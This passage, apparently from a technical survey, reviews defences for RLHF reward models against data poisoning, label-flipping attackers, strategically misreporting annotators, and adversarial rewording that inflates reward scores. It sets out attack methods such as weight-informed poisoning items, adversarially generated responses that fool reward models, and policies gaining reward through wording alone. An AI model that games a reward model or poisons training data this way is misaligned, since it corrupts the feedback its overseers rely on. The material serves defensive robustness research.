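with the last term dropped if θ·z is already above 1. A response with the middle score of 2 has z = 0, so it teaches the model nothing. An attacker who keeps submitting the same item may find that it stops working once the model fits it well, but one who can see the weights can switch to another.

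The learner here uses scores for single responses instead of comparisons. The same proof would cover comparisons if z were the winner's features minus the loser's, scaled to a length of at most 1, and if the hinge loss replaced the Bradley-Terry loss.

Regularisation limits how much false items can contribute to the length of the average weight vector to at most e/σ in the long run. In the image experiments, whose range of settings Bose and colleagues largely reused, σ ran from 0.003 to 0.06. At e = 5%, the limit is 16.7 for the weakest regularisation and 0.83 for the strongest. Like the penalty on DPO, regularisation also reduces the influence of honest ratings, which lowers performance on clean data.

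Bose and colleagues computed certificates for values of e from 1% to 5% and compared them with the damage from simulated attacks. Two of the attacks used the current weights to construct a harmful item, one with a single large step and the other with several small ones. A third reversed the label of an existing item. None of the simulated attackers planned several updates ahead.

In the image experiments, the attacks always stayed below the certificate. A valid proof guarantees this, so the result checks the calculation but doesn't show that the certificate is tight. Bose and colleagues plot the gap between the strongest attack and the certificate but don't summarise its size. The certificate may account for some of the gap, since they consider only quadratic functions λ and replace yes-or-no conditions with looser continuous ones. The attacks may also contribute, since a more patient attacker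 could improve on them.

On HelpSteer, the badly chosen settings had higher certificates and also suffered more from the attacks that Bose and colleagues ran. This suggests that the higher certificates were not just the result of a loose proof, and that certificates can help a developer avoid fragile settings even when their exact values are pessimistic.

The hinge loss also gives a rough way to interpret a certificate. A reward model that scores every response zero has a loss of 1, and any response scored with the wrong sign adds at least 1 to the total. A certified loss of 0.6 would therefore mean that, on average over time, the model gives at most 60% of responses the wrong sign. A certified loss above 1 would not rule out a model that does worse than scoring every response zero. Bose and colleagues don't report pair accuracy or how much the robust settings reduced clean performance, so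 the experiment doesn't show whether the protection was worth that reduction.

### Limits of the guarantee

ServiceNow, which employs one of the researchers, says in its plain-language account *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* that the framework can protect reward models in reinforcement learning, but the evidence covers only linear models on fixed features. The general theorem holds for any learner, but for a neural network someone would have to find a useful λ over millions or billions of parameters and then prove a limit on B. Bose and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest that AI systems might help find suitable functions.

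The certificate also limits only a long-run average, which can take many items to reach. The regularisation in the update fades out an old item over roughly 1/(ση) later items, which ranges from about 3,300 to 6.7 million for the settings in the image experiments. A low average can still include periods when the reward model is far off. If a developer trains a policy during one of these periods, the policy stays damaged after the reward model recovers.

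The proof also gives a bound for shorter periods, though Bose and colleagues don't state it. If λ is never negative, the average loss over the first T steps is at most B + λ(θ₁)/T, where θ₁ is the starting point. In the mean example, a learner that starts one unit from the truth has an average squared error of at most 0.79 over its first 100 items.

The limits on the attacker differ in how easily a developer can enforce them. Rescaling the features guarantees that no item has a length above 1, whoever wrote it. But a developer cannot determine e from the data, and an attacker with many accounts could exceed the assumed share. The model also assumes that honest items always come from the same distribution, so it leaves out the feedback loop in which a corrupted reward model changes the policy, and the policy changes what honest annotators see.

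### Guarantees over a fixed number of rounds

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have directly extended Bose and colleagues' certificate to neural reward models. Other researchers have proved guarantees for related attackers who adapt over a fixed number of rounds. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly picks two responses and asks which is better. The attacker sees the pair and the true answer before deciding whether to flip the label, and can flip at most C labels in T rounds. Unlike Bose and colleagues' attacker, this one can choose when to attack, but it can only flip labels.

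A flipped label does most harm when it concerns a kind of response that the learner knows little about. Di and colleagues' algorithm therefore gives less weight to comparisons about which it is very uncertain, and it sets the weight without looking at the label. They prove that the total reward lost is at most of order

d√T/m + dC/m

ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and m is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score gaps into preference probabilities. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. If C is a fixed number, the average loss per round falls towards zero. If the attacker flips a fixed share of labels, it doesn't.

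For realistic numbers, the bound may be too loose to be useful. With 31 features, 5% of labels flipped and score gaps of up to 4, the smallest slope is 0.018 and the second term is about 88 per round before constants, while the learner can lose at most 8 in a round.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, extend this weighting to sequences of actions and to a learner that optimises for its worst outcomes. If the learner maximises the average over the worst fifth of outcomes, the part of the bound due to flips is five times as large as for an ordinary average. They tested the method on a small simulated problem with 6,000 rounds and 20 flips. When the effects of actions on outcomes were known, the total loss was about 2,650 with the weighting and about 5,400 with a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally.

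A method that ignored the attacker sometimes lost even less. It explores less because it uses a smaller range of possible rewards, but that range becomes unreliable. With 80 flips, the true reward fell outside it at some point in every trial, while the robust methods' ranges always contained the true reward. As with the trimming methods for DPO, the learner with a valid guarantee did not always perform best.

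*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to current language models, with experiments on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The method tries small changes to a model and keeps or rejects each one, for example by a majority vote of users. Votes affect the model only through the result of each round, so an attacker has to reverse a close vote to have any effect. The paper bounds the probability that an attacker who alters m of the s votes in each of b rounds changes the final model. The bound grows in proportion to bm/√s, so it can be useful against a few false votes among millions, but not against an attacker with a constant share of the votes. If 50 of 1,000 votes in each round are false, the bound exceeds 1 after a single round.

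## Annotators who misreport to steer the result

A legitimate annotator may get an assistant closer to what they want by giving false labels than by giving honest ones. Voters face the same incentive to misreport, so results from social choice theory, the study of voting rules, apply here.

Ordinary reward-model training works like a vote count. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when annotators disagree, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda rule, which gives a response one point each time an annotator prefers it to another.

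Suppose three annotators each compare every pair among four responses. Two of them rank the responses A, B, C, D, and the other ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven, so A scores highest. If the annotator who prefers B falsely labels A as worse than C and D, A falls to six wins and B scores highest, even though two of the three annotators prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats data collection as a problem of mechanism design, in which the developer must choose rules that still work when participants try to manipulate them.

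### Strategyproofness and social welfare

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether a training method can remove the reason to lie. In their setting, each of k annotators has their own reward function, which multiplies known features of a response by that annotator's weights. The utility of a policy π to annotator i, written Jᵢ(π), is its expected reward under that function. Social welfare is the average:

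W(π) = (J₁(π) + … + J_k(π)) / k

A policy's suboptimality is the difference between its welfare and that of the best policy. Its approximation ratio is its welfare divided by that of the best policy.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can raise their own expected utility by labeling as if they had different weights, whatever the other annotators submit. It is ε-strategyproof if lying can raise that utility by at most ε. Under this definition, a liar picks false weights and answers every comparison as a person with those weights would, including the usual Bradley-Terry randomness. The definition doesn't cover someone who flips selected labels in a pattern that no weights would produce.

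The paper gives an example with two annotators and two responses. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0).

| Response | Utility to annotator 1 | Utility to annotator 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

A method that maximises welfare picks a. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, response a appears to be worth nothing to them, its apparent welfare drops to 0.25, and the method picks b. Annotator 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while welfare falls to 0.375. The lie would be hard to spot in the labels, because annotator 1 only has to choose b over a in 68% of comparisons instead of 56%.

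A single liar can do much more damage than this. In another of the paper's examples, the honest annotators all value one feature, which only response a has. Response b is very slightly better for the liar and is rich in a feature that nobody cares about. When the liar claims to care intensely about that feature, the method picks b, and welfare falls from near its maximum to almost zero. The example requires each honest annotator's preferences to be only 1/(k − 1) as strong as those the liar claims. Scaling every annotator's weights to the same length would prevent this manipulation whenever at least two annotators are honest, but wouldn't prevent the one in the two-annotator example.

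### The (k − 1)/k lower bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method has a worst-case expected suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k and an approximation ratio of at most 1/k. On a scale where each annotator's favourite response is worth 1 to them, a method with two annotators loses at least 0.5 in the worst case and achieves at most half the best possible welfare. With ten annotators, the worst-case loss is at least 0.9 and the method achieves at most a tenth of the best possible welfare.

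The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. The theorem applies when voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. If a rule always picks a single winner and gives nobody a reason to vote tactically, then one particular voter always gets their favourite.

To apply this, the proof turns every possible election into a reward-learning problem. Each option becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes an annotator who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method then gives a voting rule under which nobody gains by voting tactically, so either the same annotator always decides the result or at most two responses can ever win.

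Either restriction can greatly reduce welfare. Suppose the method always obeys the first of ten annotators, who values response A at 1 and response B at 0.99. The other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, which gives an average welfare of 0.1, although B would give 0.999. If the method can instead choose only between two fixed responses, every annotator may value both at almost 0 and a third response at 1.

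More data does not help, because the argument applies even when the method knows every annotator's reported weights exactly.

"Worst case" here means the worst combination of responses and annotator preferences for a given method. The theorem doesn't establish how often such combinations occur. If all the annotators agree, obeying one of them loses nothing. The proof also assumes that one policy serves everyone, that there are no payments, and that annotators may have any preferences over at least four responses. The printed proof requires four annotators at this step, but the argument depends on the number of responses, so the figures for k = 2 still hold.

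The proof is less secure for methods that use chance. It relies on a claim that every strategyproof random rule is a mixture of rules that always pick one annotator's favourite response and rules that only choose between two fixed responses. A simple counterexample is to pick an annotator at random and then toss a coin between their two favourite responses. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but it isn't a mixture of that kind.

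The difference matters in the case the proof uses, where each of ten annotators has a different favourite but all share a second choice worth almost as much. The coin-toss rule picks the shared response half the time and achieves about 55% of the best welfare, not 10%. If the shared response is third on everyone's list and still worth almost 1, the rule achieves only about 10%, so the counterexample invalidates the proof without refuting the theorem. Moving the shared response further down the list seems to repair the argument for random methods that use only rankings. Methods that also use the strength of preferences are harder to rule out.

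### A median for each feature

The paper's own algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids the lower bound by leaving annotators a small incentive to lie and by restricting the problem. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable. The algorithm computes one for each annotator separately and builds a confidence set of plausible weights around it. For every way of choosing one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set, it takes the median weight on each feature. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these medians. Mandal and colleagues use the same pessimism against corrupted data.

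The restriction is that the policy must be able to set each feature independently. The best policy then makes a feature as high as possible if its weight is positive and as low as possible if the weight is negative, so only the sign of the median matters.

Suppose the feature is the amount of detail, which can range from −1 to 1, and five annotators give it weights of −3, −1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The average weight is −0.1, so a method that maximises average reward gives as little detail as possible. The annotator with a weight of 2 can reverse this by claiming 3. The median is 0.5, so the median method gives as much detail as possible, and no annotator can change that by exaggerating. The three who want more detail already have it. If the other two report even lower weights, the median stays the same, and if they report weights above the median, they help the other side.

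The median method gives lower welfare here even though everyone is honest. Maximum detail has an average reward of −0.1, compared with 0.1 for minimum detail. The median ignores how strongly people feel, which makes exaggeration useless.

With exact weights, the algorithm is fully strategyproof. With a finite number of labels, it may estimate a weak preference with the wrong sign, and an annotator can reduce that risk by labeling as if they felt more strongly. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gain from lying by a quantity of order

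κ√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ grows when those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually depend only on how well the data covers the best policy. This one depends on how well it covers every policy, because a lie could steer training towards any of them.

Their bound on suboptimality, leaving out coverage and logarithms, is of order

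√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

With 30 features, the first term falls to 0.1 once there are 3,000 annotators. Each annotator would then have to make 27 billion comparisons, ignoring constants, for the second term to fall to 0.1 as well. The factor k probably exaggerates the problem, since the median weight on a feature can't move further than the largest change in any one annotator's weight.

The first term, which is supposed to vanish as the number of annotators grows, has a more serious problem. The proof treats annotators' weights as random draws and includes the claim that their median approaches their average. This fails for lopsided distributions. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, however many annotators there are. The algorithm then pushes the feature as high as possible, which gives a welfare of −0.2 when 0.2 was available.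 Convergence to the best policy therefore requires a further assumption, for example that the median and average weights have the same sign on every feature.

The preprint of the paper contains no experiments, so the case for the algorithm is theoretical.

### A cost that better training cannot remove

The earlier defences' losses on clean data, such as the accuracy lost by voting across small shards, came from particular methods, and better training could reduce them. The (k − 1)/k bound follows from the definition of strategyproofness, so it applies to every strategyproof method. Such a method can incur this loss even when every annotator is honest, because its response to honest reports must leave no annotator able to gain by misreporting.

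A developer can therefore reduce the loss in average performance only by accepting a weaker guarantee or covering fewer cases. The median algorithm does both. It requires every feature to vary freely, which is rarely possible in real responses, since a more detailed answer is usually longer too. When raising one feature also raises another, the method has to weigh them against each other. The strength of each preference then affects the result again, so annotators can influence it by exaggerating.

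The bound of 0.9 for ten annotators can't be compared directly with a measured loss of, for example, five points of pair accuracy, because the bound describes the worst case and the measured loss comes from one dataset. When annotators mostly agree, a strategyproof method might lose very little performance.

### Narrower cases, weaker guarantees and payments

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, restrict the problem in another way. They assume that the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly and that the deployed model faces a series of choices between two options. People then vote on each choice, and, as with the median, only the direction of their preference counts, not its strength. Majority voting between two options gives nobody a reason to lie, and a person's total welfare is a weighted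 sum over the choices, so nobody gains overall by misreporting. A single model can match the average effect of these votes on everyone's welfare, either exactly or as closely as desired.

They also show that every strategyproof method amounts to offering each person a menu determined by the other people's reports, then delivering that person's favourite item from it. In the five-annotator example, each of the three people who want more detail has a menu with both outcomes, because the other four are evenly split, while each of the two who want less has a menu with only one. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that explicitly describing all strategyproof methods is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite set of options.

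Strategyproofness concerns one liar at a time, and a group may still gain by lying together. Kim and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee that limits groups. If a share w of the population has the same favourite response, the policy may choose that response with a probability of at most

γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

whatever the group reports. With γ₁ = 1, a group of 20% can never push its favourite above 20%. With γ₁ = 0.5, it can reach 60%. Ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty fails this test for every γ₁, because it always chooses the response with the higher score, and a tiny change in a near tie can take a response from never chosen to always chosen.

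Choosing a random person's favourite response meets the strictest version of the guarantee, but pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to do it. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but the first half's favourite is now B instead of A. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and build a policy that satisfies a version of the guarantee.

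A developer can keep using the average by charging annotators. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves that these charges can be set so that honest reporting is best for each annotator, whatever the others report. The standard approach in economics, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each person for the harm their report does to everyone else. In the example about detail, the annotator with a weight of 2 gains 4 by claiming 3 and reversing the outcome. The other four have a combined weight of −2.5, so they lose 5 in total. The annotator is therefore charged 5, which is more than the lie gains them.

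*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes peer-prediction schemes, which use payments to elicit honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. A company that pays annotators would have to deduct money for influential labels, and it would need to know how much money the assistant's behaviour is worth to each annotator.

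## Rewritten responses at scoring time

Even if every annotator was honest and nobody tampered with the dataset, an author can still raise the score a trained reward model gives a response without improving the answer, by swapping words, adding padding or turning paragraphs into bullet points. The author may be a person whose text the model ranks, or a policy in training that produces many wordings and is updated towards those that score well.

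The threat model here is a list of permitted rewritings, such as every version of a response that can be made by replacing some of its words with listed synonyms. Each version is supposed to be as good as the original, so any change in score counts as an error.

### Margins that survive rewriting

Suppose permitted rewriting can change any response's score by at most L, and response A leads response B by a margin m. If an attacker rewrites only B, B's score rises by at most L, so A stays ahead whenever m is greater than L. If both responses can change, A may lose L while B gains L, so m has to exceed 2L to guarantee that A stays ahead.

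Take L = 0.4 and three pairs, the first of which is the boiled-egg comparison:

| Scores of A and B | Margin | Smallest margin if only B changes | Smallest margin if both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 (safe) | 0.2 (safe) |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 (safe) | −0.2 (not certified) |
| 0.2 and −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 (not certified) | −0.5 (not certified) |

If people prefer A in all three pairs, certified accuracy is two thirds against the first attacker and one third against the second.

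Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L by ten, so a developer can't certify more comparisons by scaling up the scores. In best-of-N sampling, the top response stays first under any rewriting if it leads the second by more than 2L. Policy training is less protected, because the policy can still gain up to L of extra reward on every prompt through wording alone, even if no certified comparison reverses.

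L is difficult to find because a text can have too many permitted versions to score one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed up to eight near-synonyms per word in film reviews from the IMDB dataset, which gave the median review 10³¹ permitted versions.

### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues solve this by tracking ranges instead of individual versions. Suppose a tiny model represents a word by two numbers, u and v, and scores it as 2u − v. The original word is (0.5, 0.2) and its two synonyms are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.4), so the three scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0. The interval method uses only the facts that u lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and v between 0.1 and 0.4, so it bounds the score between 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3.

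The bound is valid but loose, because no single synonym combines the highest u with the lowest v. The true L is 0.3 and the computed one is 0.6. In a neural network, each layer computes its ranges from those of the previous layer, and the excess width tends to grow from layer to layer.

Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow. They minimized a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow. The network also learned to transform its word vectors so that synonyms fit into a small box. Without that step, at most 52.2% of reviews in the development set were both correctly classified and certified.

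An ordinary convolutional network classified 89% of IMDB reviews correctly as positive or negative, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when an attacker searched for harmful substitutions. The certified network scored 81% on clean reviews, eight points lower, and 75.0% under the same attack. Its certified accuracy was 74.2%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Training on randomly substituted reviews instead takes less compute, but reached only 35.2% accuracy under attack.

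### Smoothing with random changes

Randomized smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote, without needing access to the network's layers. A small change to the input changes the mix of copies only slightly, so it can't change many votes.

The version for images, introduced in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the leading class wins at least a share p_A of the votes and no other class wins more than p_B, the result can't change within a distance of

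R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In the worst case, moving the input a distance R lowers the leader's share by R/σ standard deviations and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, and the formula gives the distance at which they meet. With σ = 0.5, a 90 to 10 vote gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99 to 1 vote gives 1.16.

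A developer could add the noise to the word vectors of both responses and take the reward model's majority preference across the noisy copies. The radius is then a distance between vectors, so someone has to check which rewritings fall within it. If each replaced word moves its vector by 0.3, the radius of 0.64 covers four replacements, at a distance of 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, but not five, at 0.67.

*SAFER*, a 2020 method for text classifiers unrelated to the reward-model study of the same name mentioned earlier, avoids this translation by randomising the words themselves. It replaces each word with a random choice from up to K related words. Synonyms have many related words in common, so the original and a rewritten version produce overlapping sets of random copies. The number q is 1 minus the product of the overlaps for all the words that an attacker might replace. No class's share of the vote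 can change by more than q, so an attacker cannot change the result if the leading class is ahead by more than 2q, which is the same condition as the margin of 2L.

The theorem also yields a certificate for scores, although *SAFER* deals only with classifiers. If a reward model's scores span a range of width W, the average score over the random copies can't move by more than qW. With ten replaceable words, each with a 99% overlap, q is 0.096, so on a scale four points wide L is 0.38, about the value in the three-pair example. Long responses are a serious problem for this kind of proof. With 100 such words, q is 0.63 and 2L is 5.1, which exceeds the whole scale, so no comparison could be certified if both responses can change.

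### The record on text classifiers

*SAFER*'s results on IMDB show how the amount of randomness affects both kinds of accuracy:

| Related words per word (K) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

A larger K makes the random copies of two synonyms more alike, which shrinks the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 23 points to 2.4. But it also makes the replacement words less related to the originals, until the model can't interpret the review. At the largest K, nearly all of the model's correct answers are certified, but there are far fewer of them. Going from K = 100 to K = 1,000 lowers both clean and certified accuracy, so a larger K doesn't always trade clean accuracy for robustness to rewriting.

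Certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.4% when *SAFER* used BERT. BERT scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under attack without the defence. On Amazon reviews, certified accuracy was only 24.9% with a convolutional network, so the IMDB figures don't show what to expect on other tasks. Figures from different papers aren't directly comparable. *SAFER* reports 79.7% certified accuracy for Jia and colleagues' method, while their own paper reports 74.2%, and the two papers use synonym lists built in different ways.

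*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to the large language model ChatGPT-3.5, using only its public interface. The method shortens the text to its most important words, keeps a random selection of those and replaces the rest with synonyms. It then groups the resulting copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The average certified radius was 1.58 replaced words for short film-review sentences, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematics problems, compared with 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92 for an earlier smoothing method.

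The radii are small because a single changed word can appear in many of the copies. Suppose a text has 20 words and each copy keeps six. A changed word survives in 30% of copies, so an attacker who changes one word can shift at most 30% of a two-way vote, and the leader needs more than 80% to be safe. If two words change, at least one survives in 52% of copies, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough to guarantee the result. Keeping fewer words allows a larger radius but gives the model less text to judge.

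These radii warrant caution. The counting argument requires a copy to look the same before and after the attack whenever the changed word was among those removed, but if the method looks up synonyms of the removed word, a changed word leads to different synonyms. Wang and colleagues multiply the bound by a factor between 0 and 1 to account for how stable this step is, and a factor set too low would overstate the radius. They also measure the radius on the shortened text, but one changed word in the full text might alter which words the shortening step keeps.

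In a separate test with the open model Vicuna, clean accuracy was 91.0% on film-review sentences and 84.3% on news. Two standard attacks still succeeded 27% to 41% of the time.

These three methods certify classifiers, not reward models. Smoothing would also take a lot of computation for a reward model in regular use. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 copies of each input, and at that rate best-of-16 sampling would require 16,000 scorings per prompt. The certificate of Ono and colleagues does apply to a reward model, but it covers changes to the model's weights rather than to the text it scores. Work on reward models and rewritten text has mostly measured robustness rather than certified it.

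### Which changes unsettle reward models

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 public reward models on comparisons from the RM-Bench benchmark. For each comparison, they recorded the Bradley-Terry probability that the model assigned to the better response before and after they changed the prompt or both responses. To check whether chance could explain a drop, they randomly reversed the signs of the changes in probability many times and counted how often the average drop was at least as large as the one they had observed.

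The table counts the models whose confidence fell significantly on the chat comparisons, at the 5% level:

| Change | Part changed | Models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Responses | 22 |
| Synonyms for key words | Responses | 20 |
| Irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Irrelevant username | Prompt | 12 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Translation with added detail and Markdown formatting | Responses | 11 |
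| Markdown formatting | Responses | 9 |
| Added length and detail | Responses | 4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Emphasis on the main instruction | Prompt | 2 |

Starling-RM-34B, tulu-2-dpo-13b and two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had no significant drop on any test. The most fragile model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, failed eight of the ten tests. Across models, the drops were smaller in mathematics and code than in chat and safety.

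A model's confidence can drop without reversing any comparison. If it falls from 95% to 85% on every pair, the test will easily detect the drop, although the order of every pair is unchanged. Zang and colleagues report the drop relative to its variation across pairs, which doesn't show how many comparisons reversed. Some loss of confidence may also be reasonable. They describe synonyms and translation as altering the semantic core of a response, and a model's score should be allowed to change when the meaning really changes.

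They then tested whether the audit predicts what happens to a policy. They trained two policies with each of ten reward models, five with low measured risk and five with high. One policy in each pair was trained under normal conditions and the other with altered prompts and restyled responses. GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the less often the policy trained under altered conditions won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is good evidence that the drops matter in training, though ten models chosen from the two ends of the scale will tend to show a stronger correlation than ten chosen at random. GPT-5 also compared policies only within each pair, so the result doesn't show which reward model trains the best policy.

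### Finding failures and training on them

The robust model in *reWordBench* learned from paraphrases and lost 3.1 points on ordinary chat comparisons. Two later methods look for a given reward model's mistakes and add them to the training data.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which starts with a policy that already writes good answers. At each step, REFORM picks one of the policy's most likely next tokens that the reward model scores poorly, with an adjustment intended to keep the text fluent. The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers that the model overrates. REFORM does this for the 5% of training comparisons with the lowest loss, keeps the rewritten answers that reverse the model's ordering, labels them correctly and trains a new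 reward model on the enlarged dataset.

With REFORM, pair accuracy on clean data was 62.7% on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, down from 63.3% with ordinary training, and 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, down from 68.8%. Each test had 512 pairs, so the differences are about three pairs and nine pairs, too small to establish a real loss. To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model make responses wordier, capitalise or misspell harmful words, or repeat harmful phrases. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary training did, but it did slightly worse on capitalisation.

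Policies trained with the REFORM reward model were slightly less harmful according to Gemini, and their text was about as readable. With DPO, their answers became a little less varied. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim robustness to every paraphrase. They suggest that a guarantee would have to cover changes in a model's internal representation of the text instead of changes in the text itself.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the attacker much more freedom, since its responses needn't resemble any existing answer. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to write responses on which two reward models disagree most. The target model scores these responses above average, while a second model, used as a rough check on quality, scores them very low.

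Human judges agreed that the target model preferred the worse response in 100% of the attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model had passed all ten of Zang and colleagues' chat tests, but it gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, a flaw those tests would not have revealed. The 70B model rewarded gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the 340B model rewarded missing punctuation.

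Success rates depend heavily on the judge, though. For the 70B model, the success rate was 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 24% with Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the attacks may fool the AI judges too.

One repair method adds about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer beats an adversarial one, then retrains the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack stopped working. The model's average score on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons, rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Its score fell by 1.1 points on easy chat comparisons and rose by 2.9 on hard ones.

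The larger benefit came in policy training, where the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In an experiment with a simulated true reward, the best policy was only a little better, so the method mostly delays when training goes wrong. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the policies worse, probably because the attacks are too similar.

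Neither REFORM nor Adv-RM comes with a guarantee against new attacks, and Adv-RM also misses any response that both reward models overrate.

### What synonym lists leave out

A certificate against word substitutions would not have prevented the failures Adv-RM found. Jia and colleagues' proof covers replacing words but not inserting or deleting them, so it doesn't apply to padding, repeated prompts or inserted gibberish. Bukharin and colleagues also tested the same three reward models with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. Human judges counted it as successful in 13% to 20% of cases. In the paper's simulated setting, it never produced a response that the reward model scored above average and the true reward placed in the worst 5%. Zang and colleagues found that synonyms reduce the confidence of 20 of 26 models. This is consistent with the TextFooler results, because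 a response can lose some of its margin over a bad one and still score higher.

Synonym lists can also include words that differ too much in meaning. Wang and colleagues open with a sentence about an airline's "thoughtful" response to delayed flights. A language model rates the sentence as positive, but rates it as mixed when "polite" replaces "thoughtful". They present this as an error, but calling a response polite is arguably weaker praise. Chaining synonyms makes the problem worse. Jia and colleagues considered treating all connected synonyms as the same word and found that 19,122 of their 50,000 words would merge, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They rejected the idea and allowed only one substitution per position.

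Mangal and colleagues concede that a fixed limit on small changes fits real attackers badly, since it excludes some changes attackers can make and includes others they can't. They defend the limit as a minimum requirement, arguing that nobody can formally define which inputs mean the same thing. A reward model that reverses its preference when a word is replaced with a synonym has a fault worth fixing. But meeting this requirement is weak evidence that a reward model is safe against a policy that can write anything.

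For some manipulations, a developer can get a complete guarantee without any of this mathematics. A reward model that converts all text to lower case before scoring gives the same score however the author capitalises it, so L is zero for that change. Stripping Markdown does the same for formatting that Markdown controls. However, the model can then no longer reward a response for using capital letters or a table when the user asked for them. Padding is harder to remove because extra words sometimes contain extra information.

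### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Imperfect training may explain part of the accuracy loss in the text-classification experiments. Jia and colleagues' certified network reached only 86% accuracy on the reviews it was trained on, below the ordinary network's 89% on held-out reviews. Making the network larger didn't help. They suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the loss, but it's unclear how much would remain after perfect training.

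*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) constructs a problem in which some loss is unavoidable. To translate it to reward models, suppose that one cue about substance identifies the better response 95% of the time, and that 900 cues about style each lean towards the better response by 0.1 standard deviations. One style cue alone is right 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 is right 99.9% of the time, so a model that maximises clean accuracy will use style.

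An attacker who can shift every style cue by 0.2 reverses the direction of all 900, and the same average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this problem any model with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. A model that uses only substance gets 95% with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is five points lower because it ignores cues that are informative only while nobody manipulates them, not because it is badly trained.

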